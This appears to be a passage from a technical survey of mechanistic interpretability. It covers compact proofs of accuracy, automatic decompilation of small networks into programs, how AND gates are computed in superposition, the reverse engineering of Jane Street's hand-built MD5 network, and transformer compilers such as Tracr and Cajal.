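Ablations show how well an interpretation fits on average. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test: using the interpretation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input proves such a bound without any understanding of how the network works. A *compact proof* needs much less computation, which is possible only if it uses correct facts about how the network works. The proof must assume the worst possible value for anything the interpretation does not explain. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

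Their networks had a different task, finding the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were transformers without MLP layers, and they solved it by paying about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next lower one, then copying whatever received the most attention. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof and applied them to 151 trained networks. These are the average results for three of them:

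| Proof | Facts used | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | None | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| "Cubic" | The network's computation splits into three paths, and the order of the inputs barely matters | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best "sub-cubic" | Also, attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to | about 2 million | 70.2% |

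The cubic proof relies on a theorem about this architecture. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, it is also right on the more varied inputs made from them. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Another sixteenfold reduction in work lowers it by 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy did not change, but the proofs could guarantee less because the interpretation left small errors unexplained. In practice such errors mostly cancel as they pass through several matrices, but without a reason for the cancellation, a proof has to assume that they add up. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists, which would make the method hard to apply to deep networks.

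Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied this test to modular addition, using networks of the Pizza type with 512 hidden units. They pointed out that the earlier work had described what goes into and comes out of the MLP layer, but had checked the step between by trying every input. Their own explanation is that the layer performs numerical integration, which means estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Leaving aside the distance factor, a hidden unit with phase φ contributes

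ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ).

The exact area under this curve, as φ goes once round the circle, is ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score the network has to compute. A real layer has only a limited number of phases, so it approximates the area with rectangles, one per unit. In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the phases were spread fairly evenly and each output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, as the formula requires.

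Trying all inputs showed that the rectangles missed the true area by 3 to 5 per cent. The compact proof could guarantee only that the error was below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something real, but this one is more than ten times the actual error. The researchers could not find a proof that needed little computation to show that errors from crowded and sparse stretches of phases offset each other. The explanation also requires each hidden unit's input and output weights to have the same main frequency. This held for every hidden unit in 100 of the 151 networks they trained from different starting points.

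The closer study also corrected the Pizza account. The Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the network's total scores, but the Pizza formula explained only 86 per cent. The difference came from a weaker wave in most hidden units, at twice the main frequency. This wave strengthens the score when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza method is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra waves but thought they did not significantly affect the answers.

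### Automatic decompilation

All of this took a great deal of expert work for one small task. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for small recurrent networks, whose memory from one step to the next is called the hidden state. Their system, MIPS, works as follows:

1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights using changes that leave the network's behaviour the same, and rounds those that are nearly whole numbers.
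3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to label the clusters with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into a lookup table.
4. It searches for the shortest formula that matches the table and writes the result as a Python program.

Without the simplification, MIPS produced a program for summing the last five numbers that was full of constants such as 198, 483 and 472. With it, the program stored the last five numbers and returned a + b + c + d + e. MIPS also recovered the textbook chain of full adders from a network trained to add binary numbers. Michaud and colleagues then used a program verifier to prove that the code adds binary numbers of any length.

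MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all of which the networks had learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that was new at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but failed 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS failed when hidden states were too noisy to form a clean table, or when the network stored information in continuous quantities, as it did when finding the most common digit. It recovered a program for running sums modulo 3, but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. One reason may be that the networks arranged the numbers around a circle, which would not fit the straight grid that MIPS looks for.

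Two papers from 2026 extend automatic decompilation to transformers. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that is easy to decompile. Each attention head learns to copy a single value from one position, and each small MLP usually receives just two numbers, so a search program can find a formula for each part. The method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks they shared, and could also handle continuous quantities. But it works only on this special architecture, not on ordinary transformers.

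*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers of a standard design into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. If a network's normalization steps can be made linear, an exact translation into the researchers' version of RASP always exists, but its length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is no easier to understand than the weights. The researchers then removed every part that made little difference and accepted the shorter program if it matched the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

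This often produced readable programs, such as one that finds the majority symbol by counting. It worked for networks that could handle longer inputs than those in their training data, but not for others. Huang and colleagues take the failures as a sign that those networks do not work like simple programs, although the method may have missed some programs. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) has since applied a related idea to parts of larger language models.

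### Why these networks were readable

The researchers knew which function each network computed, so they could guess what its parts were and check the answers without error. The networks were also small enough to run on every input. Few networks outside research have either advantage.

Modular addition also has a strong symmetry. Adding 1 to a moves the answer one place round the circle, wherever a started, and subtracting 1 from b moves it back. Rotations behave the same way, which is why waves suit the task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to networks trained on other operations with similar symmetry, such as combining two reorderings of a list, but noted that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

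Networks can also learn multiplication modulo p, but Gromov found no formula for the weights, and when later researchers applied the usual Fourier transform, the trained weights seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that this was the wrong transform for multiplication. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6, because the powers repeat after six steps. Multiplying nonzero numbers therefore means adding their exponents modulo p − 1. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the trained weights consist of a few clean waves, as they do for addition, and the network is doing modular addition on the exponents.

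The networks also had more neurons than the task required. Nanda and colleagues' network had 512 hidden units for five frequencies, and 44 of those units carried only frequency 14. Most units carried a single frequency, so the researchers could group them by frequency and study each group separately. Neurons cannot be grouped this way in a network with more features than neurons.

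## Many AND gates packed into few neurons

Large language models probably have many more features than neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a count of about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers thought the full number could be orders of magnitude higher. A network with one neuron per feature would have to be far larger than these models.

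Features can share neurons because they are *sparse*, meaning that only a few are present in any one input. The simplest example stores two features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, where neither feature is ever negative. ReLU(h) returns f₁ whenever f₂ is 0, and ReLU(−h) returns f₂ whenever f₁ is 0. The method fails only when both features are present. If each is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. The nonlinear step is essential because, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, any linear readout of two features from one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

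*Polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, also occur in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding one does not prove that a network has too few neurons.

A network has to compute new features from old ones as well as store them. For AND gates, the questions are how many a layer can compute with fewer neurons than gates, and whether anyone can then find them in the weights.

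### One gate spread over several neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* that networks solve this problem by *feature channel coding*, in which each gate has a set of neurons called its code. In their example, the code for x₃ AND x₆ consists of neurons 4 and 10. Both inputs have weight 1 into those two neurons and weight 0 into all others, and every neuron has bias −1. Neurons 4 and 10 therefore both compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is the AND of the two inputs. The next layer can read the gate by averaging the two neurons.

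Two neurons for one gate is wasteful until gates begin to share. Suppose that a second gate, x₁ AND x₅, has the code {4, 7}. Neuron 4 then computes ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + x₅ + x₆ − 1), and the two gates interfere:

| Inputs that are 1 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 10 | Neuron 7 | Reading for x₃ AND x₆ | Reading for x₁ AND x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃, x₆ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
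| x₁, x₃, x₅ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

With two active inputs, the false reading is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of neurons in each code, here one half. If each code had six neurons and the two codes shared one, the false reading would be one sixth, and a threshold at one half would remove it. Sparsity matters because a third active input, as in the last row, raises the false reading for x₃ AND x₆ to 1, the same as a true reading. With six-neuron codes, it would be one third.

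Long codes with small overlaps allow many gates. For example, 256 neurons can be arranged in 16 columns of 16, with each code taking one neuron from each column. The Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code, gives 65,536 such sets, no two of which share more than three neurons. If each gate has its own pair of inputs and at most two inputs are active, no false reading exceeds 3/16. The layer thus computes 256 times as many gates as it has neurons, but each input needs 16 nonzero weights instead of the one it would need in a network with one neuron per gate.

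### All pairs at once

The hardest version of the task is the *universal AND problem*, in which one hidden layer must compute the AND of every pair of m inputs so that a linear readout can recover each result. Using one neuron per pair would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for 100 inputs. Each input belongs to m − 1 gates, so it can't just use the code of one of them.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* connects each input to its own random set of neurons instead. Each neuron has bias −1 and weight 1 from every input connected to it, so it is active when at least two of those inputs are 1. To compute the AND of two inputs, the readout averages the neurons connected to both. Other active inputs add noise, but few of the averaged neurons are connected to them.

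Adler and Shavit set a different task. A user chooses any list of m′ ANDs, in any order, and a single architecture has to compute whichever list its weights specify. Its inputs and outputs must both be in superposition. These are the main bounds, leaving out constant factors:

| Task | Active inputs | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of m inputs, each input separate | At most s, fixed | log⁸ m neurons are enough |
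| All pairs of m inputs already in superposition | At most s, fixed | √m neurons are enough, times powers of log m |
| A deep circuit with m gates per layer | At most s in every layer | m^(2/3)·s² neurons per layer are enough, times powers of log m |
| Any chosen list of m′ ANDs | At most 2 | √m′·log m′ neurons and m′·log² m′ weights are enough |
| The same, lower limit | 2 | m′·log m′ bits of weights, and so √(m′·log m′) neurons, are necessary |

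The lower limit comes from counting, like Shannon's argument about circuits. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and about 2^18,900 ordered lists of 1,000 pairs. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must hold at least 18,900 bits. At eight bits per weight, that fills a 49-by-49 matrix. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make mistakes on a fraction of inputs. Converting the limit on bits into a limit on neurons assumes square weight matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight.

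Shi and colleagues explain that the bounds differ because they apply to different tasks. All the pairs of 1,000 inputs make 499,500 gates, whose square root is 707, but the second row of the table allows a width that grows only as the square root of 1,000. "All pairs" is a single fixed task, so its weights don't need to encode a choice of gates. The first three rows also don't count the readout, which has to pick out each gate separately.

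For chosen lists, the limit means that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n gates. The same neurons can store exponentially many sparse features in n, so computing with features takes many more neurons than storing them.

These results describe how the number of neurons grows, and the constants can cancel the savings at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million inputs. The full formula divides this by the square of the permitted error, so an error of 0.1 gives 2.5 trillion neurons if the unknown constant is 1, whereas one neuron per pair would take only 500 billion. In Adler and Shavit's construction, allowing v active inputs instead of two multiplies the number of neurons by about v·2ᵛ·log m, which is more than 10,000 for ten active inputs.

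*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives explicit constants for a related task, in which one threshold unit per gate reads the AND of each pair of features from a vector that stores the features in random directions. For ten active features out of a million, its formulas give a vector of roughly 1,400 to 2,600 numbers, depending on the units' biases and on what counts as success. Requiring every gate to be right with high probability takes a shorter vector than requiring the average number of errors to be negligible. Gates share features, so one misread feature can make many ANDs wrong at once, and these rare bursts of errors raise the average. The task still needs 500 billion threshold units, one for each pair.

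### A dense alternative

The constructions so far connect each neuron to a small share of the inputs. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal AND problem, mostly with 100 inputs of which three were active, and found that every neuron instead had a substantial weight from every input. These weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

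For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups. Group A has weight 0.1 from both inputs, group C has −0.25 from both, and groups B₁ and B₂ have one of each. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the groups produce these outputs:

| Group | Neither input on | Only the second on | Only the first on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ (0.1 from the first input) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
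| B₂ (0.1 from the second input) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. Every neuron in the layer contributes to all 4,950 gates, including this one. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the whole layer. Training did not assign one neuron to each gate, even when the layer was wide enough.

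Newgas estimates that the variance of the noise is proportional to s²/d for s active inputs and d neurons, which is lower than for the sparse construction if s is small and d is large. The comparison is rough, and the sparse construction would hardly be sparse at the sizes in the experiment. Its formula for the probability of a connection, log² m/√d, gives 0.67 for 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons if the logarithm is natural. Weight decay also favours spreading a computation over many weights, because ten weights of 0.1 have a total squared size of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1.

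When ten or more inputs were active, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as 0.4·(v₁ + v₂) instead of the AND of v₁ and v₂. The readout had 10 million weights for 1,000 neurons, so the network saved neurons but not weights.

A similar pattern appeared when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* proves that every AND can be read from a wide enough random layer. The readout adds the outputs of neurons where the two inputs' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those where the signs differ. If all weights are 1 or −1 and both inputs are on, the same-sign neurons output 2 or 0, which averages 1, and the opposite-sign neurons output 0. If only one input is on, both groups average 0.5 and the difference is 0. Being able to read an AND from a network's activations therefore doesn't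 show that the network uses it.

### Codes in trained networks

Adler and colleagues looked for gates that a network does use. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and one output on a formula of eight ANDs joined by ORs:

(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR (x₂ AND x₆) OR …

Each input appeared in exactly one AND. The raw first-layer weights showed no obvious pattern, but one appeared when the two inputs of each AND were placed side by side and only the hidden neurons with a positive weight to the output were kept. Each remaining neuron had almost identical weights for the two inputs of each pair. The neurons where both weights were positive formed the pair's code, which was {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15} for x₃ AND x₁₁ and {0, 6, 8, 14} for x₉ AND x₁₃. These neurons had clearly negative biases, as AND gates require.

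Although the network had two hidden units for every gate, its codes overlapped, and neuron 4 belonged to four of them. Adler and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that gradient descent is more likely to reach overlapping codes because there are many more ways to compute the formula with them than with one neuron per gate.

The hidden units with negative output weights cancel interference. If x₃ and x₄ are both 1, no AND is true, but their codes share neurons 0 and 4, which produce some false signal. Neuron 3 counteracts that signal because it has positive weights from both inputs and a negative weight to the output. If x₃ and x₁₁ are both 1, their weights into neuron 3 have opposite signs and largely cancel, so neuron 3 does little to suppress the true signal.

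Sorting the columns required knowing the formula, but a second procedure recovered the formula from the first-layer weights alone. It takes the absolute value of every weight and matches each input to the one whose column correlates most closely with its own. This works because paired inputs have equal weights in the positive neurons and opposite weights in the negative ones, so their absolute values match in both. Across many random formulas, the procedure almost always recovered the formula exactly when the network had enough training data to generalize. It assumes that every input belongs to one pair.

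The recovered logic may differ in form from what the researchers expected. They also trained a network on ORs joined by ANDs, expecting the first layer to compute the ORs. Instead, the network used an equivalent formula, computing (NOT a) AND (NOT b) for each pair of inputs, and a negative output weight turned any such signal into a "no". Similarly, a decompiler for ordinary programs recovers an equivalent program rather than the original source code.

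In a task that resembles one-dimensional vision, a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden units had to detect four 1s in a row. On average, 12.8 neurons coded for each possible position. Adler and colleagues extracted these codes from the weights and used them to decode the positive neurons' outputs. This decoder gave the wrong yes-or-no answer about 7 per cent of the time, against about 1 per cent for the whole network. The codes therefore explain most of the network's behaviour, but the network avoids most of the decoder's errors by using something the codes leave out, possibly the negative neurons, which the decoder ignored.

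### When the codes no longer fit

Adler and colleagues compared the codes with chance using ANDs of four inputs, which they call clauses. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units, and the formulas had 2 to 64 clauses. A neuron codes for a clause if its output weight and its weights from all four inputs are positive. With 64 hidden units and four clauses, each clause had about 14 such neurons. About half the output weights and about half the input weights were positive, so random signs would give each clause only about two such neurons (32 × 1/16).

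As the number of clauses grew, the codes became shorter. Errors appeared once the average fell below a value between 1.5 and 2 neurons per clause, which happened when there were about as many clauses as hidden units. A simple count predicts this. With 32 hidden units, about 16 have positive output weights, and each has about 16 positive weights from the inputs, or 256 in total. A clause uses four of them in each coding neuron, so there is room for 64 coding positions, or two each for 32 clauses. Making more weights positive would not help, because a neuron could then no longer tell four inputs of one clause from four inputs of different clauses. (The count is not a strict limit, since clauses with an input in common can share its positive weights.)

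Networks with several outputs failed at a similar point. With 32 hidden units and eight clauses per output, test accuracy was 97.3 per cent for two outputs and 95.1 per cent for three. With four outputs, or 32 clauses in total, the networks gave wrong answers about a third of the time. Adler and colleagues conclude that training finds no alternative, or "Plan B", once the codes no longer fit.

Something else could cause both shorter codes and errors, so an experiment that changes how much clauses share neurons is better evidence. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a network with eight hidden neurons on a formula of eight clauses, each with four inputs, and it reached 78.7 per cent accuracy. They then split every neuron into two, divided its inputs between the halves, and continued training with the same number of nonzero weights. Accuracy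 rose to 99.4 per cent when each clause's inputs stayed together. Choosing that split required knowing the formula, but even a random split reached 88.7 per cent. Two clauses collide when all eight of their inputs feed the same neuron, and Kong and colleagues estimate that doubling the neurons makes such collisions about 128 times rarer. Wider layers with the same number of nonzero weights also improved small image classifiers.

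These trained networks failed at around one clause per neuron, so they were not computing more gates than they had neurons. The theoretical constructions show that weights for much denser packing exist, but ordinary training did not find them here. Adler and colleagues report that networks can handle many more clauses if each has only two inputs.

### Interchangeable codes

The choice of loss can determine whether a network learns to compute more functions than it has neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 hidden units to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. These functions are not AND gates, but they also outnumber the neurons. The network computed half of them perfectly and failed to compute the other half when trained with the usual squared loss, but it computed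 all 100 approximately when the loss was the fourth power of the error.

The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily. An error of 1 adds 1 to either loss, while ten errors of 0.4 add 1.6 to the squared loss and 0.26 to the fourth-power loss. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried had this effect. An earlier experiment with a similar network seemed to show packing under squared loss, but according to Shi and colleagues, later work traced its advantage to a side connection that mixed the inputs into the target.

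The packed network's weights were easy to describe. Each input had large positive weights into five to seven neurons, called its code, and small negative weights into the rest. Each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. They then replaced all 10,000 weights with a table of the codes and three numbers: one value for weights inside a code, one for weights outside it, and a scale for the output. The loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times when half the inputs were ignored.

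Codes the researchers generated themselves, with small overlaps, did just as well, at 1.12 times the loss. The choice of neurons for each input is therefore largely arbitrary, like a compiler's choice of register for a variable. A reader needs the table to follow the computation, but may not find a reason for each entry.

### Logic without an address

In a compiled program, an instruction has an address, and overwriting it changes that one operation. No single weight or neuron in these networks is an instruction in that sense. Deleting neuron 4 from the 16-input network would weaken four gates but probably remove none, since x₃ AND x₁₁ would still have five of its six neurons. The weight from x₃ to neuron 4 doesn't represent any particular gate either. An AND is a relation between many weights, in which two columns agree across a set of neurons that have negative biases and positive output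 weights. In these cases, people have been able to read the logic from the weights.

Training with sparse weights aims to prevent such sharing. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) goes further and restricts training to networks that exactly compute combinations of AND, XOR and OR. This makes their logic readable, but the method applies to functions of bit strings, where the inputs already have clear meanings.

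Researchers had similar help when they successfully read ordinary trained networks. They chose the formulas, the inputs were bits, and nearly all the networks had one hidden layer. Most important, each column of the weight matrix belonged to one known input. When Adler and colleagues scrambled the inputs with a fixed matrix before the first layer, the trained weights looked random again. Multiplying the weights by the same matrix recovered the codes, but this required knowing the matrix. In a deep network, the inputs to a later layer are features that earlier layers have mixed together, and researchers don't know the matrix that describes the mixture. Adler and colleagues propose working it out one layer at a time, but they have no general method for any layer after the first.

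## A hash function written into a network's weights

The researchers who decoded the trained networks for modular addition and AND gates already knew which function to look for. Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle in which solvers had to find the function themselves, given a complete network whose weights people had written. The network output 0 for the sample input "vegetable dog" and for nearly every other input. The puzzle page's only advice was to start with the last two layers. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), the network takes up to 55 characters and has 2,721 layers of weights, which fill 1.1 gigabytes.

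The network computes MD5, a *hash function*, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. For MD5, that length is 128 bits, or 16 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, but a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, adding a full stop to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the start of its hash from 9e107d9d to e4d909c2. A hash is quick to compute, but finding an input that produces a given hash is meant to be infeasible.

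MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers and updates them in 64 steps. Each step combines three of the numbers with Boolean gates, adds the result to the fourth number, a piece of the message and a constant, rotates the bits of the sum, and adds one of the other numbers. Logic gates and adders are therefore enough to build it. Jane Street's designers fitted an addition into about 20 layers by computing the carries in parallel.

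### Reading the last two layers

Jane Street's account follows one solver, a final-year university student named Alex. He plotted the last layer and saw only whole numbers, so he knew that someone had designed the weights. The layer had sixteen weights of 1, then sixteen of −2, then sixteen of 1. The layer before it contained three copies of the same weights, with biases that differed by 1 from copy to copy. For each byte v of the result, the two layers together compute

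ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

where x is a whole number stored in the biases. For the first byte, x is 199:

| v | ReLU(v − 200) | −2·ReLU(v − 199) | ReLU(v − 198) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 199 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 201 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

Below x all three units output 0, and above x their contributions cancel, so the sum is 1 only when v equals x. The last layer adds the sums for all 16 bytes and a bias of −15. If every byte matches, the total is 16 − 15 = 1. Otherwise the total is 0 or less, and a final ReLU makes the output 0.

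This design also prevents a solver from finding the right input by gradient descent. The slope of the output with respect to the input is zero at every wrong input, so the solver can't use it to decide how to adjust the input.

### From two million nodes to a guess

Alex knew that the network compared a 16-byte result with a stored target, but not how the other layers produced the result. After hours of tracing connections by hand, he tried to find the right input with a solver. He rewrote the network as equations and inequalities in whole numbers, with an extra variable for each ReLU to record whether its input was negative. The solver ran without finishing.

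He then simplified the network, using changes that leave every output the same:

- A unit with a single incoming weight of 1 and no bias just copies a value, so he merged it with its source. In about 1,500 layers, 80 per cent of the units did this.
- A unit with no negative incoming weights or bias never receives a negative sum. Its ReLU has no effect, so he connected its inputs directly to the next layer.
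- Two units in a layer with identical inputs and weights always agree, so he merged them.

In this architecture, each layer receives values only from the layer before it, so the network has to copy a value through every layer until it is needed. Removing such redundancy reduced the number of units from about 2 million to 75,000.

The solver still did not finish, so Alex worked out the range of values each unit could take. For instance, if a and b are 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is also 0 or 1. Because many ranges were this narrow, he could restate the problem for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. The SAT solver reduced the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day, and then stalled.

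Alex then turned from the weights to the designer's intentions. He reasoned that a SAT solver could probably have cracked random weights, so the designer must have chosen a function that resists search, and hash functions are the usual example. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical cycles. He asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and it answered that nearly all of them do. The clue was therefore weak, and standard descriptions of MD5 have 64 steps rather than 32. He then ran the network on some strings and compared the values in the second-to-last layer with several hashes of the same strings, and only MD5 matched.

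| What Alex established | How |
|---|---|
| The network compares 16 bytes with a stored target | Reading the weights |
| Most units are redundant | Rewriting the weights by general rules |
| The function is probably a hash | Guessing what a puzzle designer would choose |
| The hash is MD5 | Running the network and comparing outputs |

### An unintended bug

Matching a few outputs does not prove that the network always computes MD5, and Alex noticed that it returned the wrong hash for long inputs. To find out why, he had Google's Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program and recorded each variable's values as it ran. He then searched the network for units that took the same values in the same order. Once he knew which units held which variables, he could trace a long input through the network until the network's values differed from the program's.

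The error was in the first seven layers. MD5's calculation includes the message's length in bits, stored as a series of bytes with the smallest part first. A byte holds at most 255. A message of 48 characters has 384 bits, which should be stored as 128, 1, 0, 0, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. When later layers converted the 384 into eight binary digits, the lowest came out as 130 and the other seven as 1. The error affects every message of 32 characters (256 bits) or more.

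Alex could then write a modified version of MD5 that made the same errors as the network. He had hoped the bug was a deliberate weakness that would let him reverse the hash, but Jane Street told him it was an accident. He could find this out because the network, unlike a trained one, had designers who could say what they had intended.

### Searching for the input

Alex now knew what the network did with any input, but he still had to find the input that made it output 1. A blind search for an input with a given 128-bit hash would take around 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. Jane Street had made the search much easier by leaving hints that the answer was two lower-case English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, without success. A longer list contained the answer, "bitter lesson". This is the title of a 2019 essay by Richard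 Sutton, who argues that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge.

*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* finds the phrase in about 1.2 seconds using the last two layers, and concludes that the solution never needed the other 2,719. But those two layers contain only a target hash, which is useful only to someone who knows that the other layers compute MD5. The search also started with phrases from Sutton's essay.

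The puzzle shows that people can decompile weights that someone wrote deliberately, even for a long computation, but that having the program does not answer every question about it. MD5's source code has been public for decades, and this has not made the hash any easier to reverse. Decompiling did help with the search, because an ordinary MD5 program runs far faster than a gigabyte of weights. But if the secret had been a long random string, Alex would have understood every weight without knowing which input made the network output 1. A designer could use the same equality test to make a network behave differently on one secret input, and an interpretation of the weights could reveal the test without revealing the input.

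Alex's methods also depended on weights that ordinary training rarely produces. His merging rule needs weights of exactly 1, and his bounds were useful because most values were 0 or 1.

### Compilers for transformers

Jane Street's designers built one network for one function, whereas a compiler can build a network for any program in a given language. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the language into which later researchers decompiled small transformers. RASP's variables are sequences with one value for each position in the input. One kind of operation changes each value separately, as a transformer's MLP layers do. The other, "select" followed by "aggregate", picks out certain positions and averages their values, as attention does.

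Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler from RASP to transformer weights. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It takes three lines of code:

- is_x = (tokens == "x")
- prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
- frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

For the input "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects the current position and all earlier ones, and the third averages is_x over them to give 1, ½, ⅓, ½.

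Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and determines which values each variable can take. It then converts each operation into a small MLP or an attention head and assigns these parts to layers. It gives every variable its own slots in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each position carries from layer to layer, and then writes out the weight matrices. In the example, 12 of the residual stream's 14 slots hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. An MLP computes is_x, and an attention head computes the average, frac_prevs. An intermediate language, Craft, keeps a label for every slot, so the compiled network comes with variable names.

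An attention head can only average values, so it cannot count directly. To count the w positions it selects, the head also attends to a marker at the start of the input. The marker has the value 1 and every other position has the value 0, so the average is 1/(1 + w), which an MLP converts into w. Tracr uses this method to sort numbers by counting how many numbers in the list are smaller than each one. For the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, starting from 0.

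RASP has no loops that depend on the input. *ALTA*, a later language and compiler, adds them and can produce transformers that compute parity and addition for inputs of any length. Neither language helps with tasks that nobody can specify. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, because they think no programming language can express one.

A program can also guide training instead of replacing it. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on a counting task and penalized it for attending to positions their RASP program did not select. The transformer reached 99.9 per cent accuracy, and its attention patterns resembled the program's. The program supplied intermediate answers, as running parities do for a network learning parity.

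### Leaving part of the program to training

*Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) presents Cajal, a language for programs that are partly written and partly learned. Cajal works with Boolean values and compiles to linear neurons, which have no ReLU. It represents "true" by the pair (1, 0) and "false" by (0, 1). A single number for each would not work, because a linear neuron with one input has only one weight. If "true" were 2 and "false" were 5, a function that always returned "true" would have to multiply 2 by 1 and 5 by 0.4. With pairs, a 2-by-2 matrix can send "true" and "false" to any two results, because its first column is the result for "true" and its second is the result for "false".

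A function of two inputs uses the first input to choose the matrix for the second. For XOR, "true" selects a matrix that swaps the two numbers in the pair, and "false" selects one that leaves them unchanged. The proof that no single threshold unit can compute XOR does not apply here, because it covers only units with fixed weights. Cajal's programs must generally use each variable exactly once, which keeps them linear. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proved that the compiled neurons always give the same result as the program.

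Because the compiled neurons are differentiable, gradient descent can train other networks connected to them. In one experiment, a network had to return an image of a handwritten digit unchanged if it showed a 1 and otherwise turn it into a 1. The researchers wrote the "if" in Cajal and trained networks to recognize a 1 and to draw one. Networks with compiled parts learned faster and from less data, and were easier to debug.

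### When the weights are the processor

Tracr puts a program into the weights. Another approach is to put an interpreter there and supply the program as input. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, described a transformer that runs in a loop and whose input contains both instructions and data.

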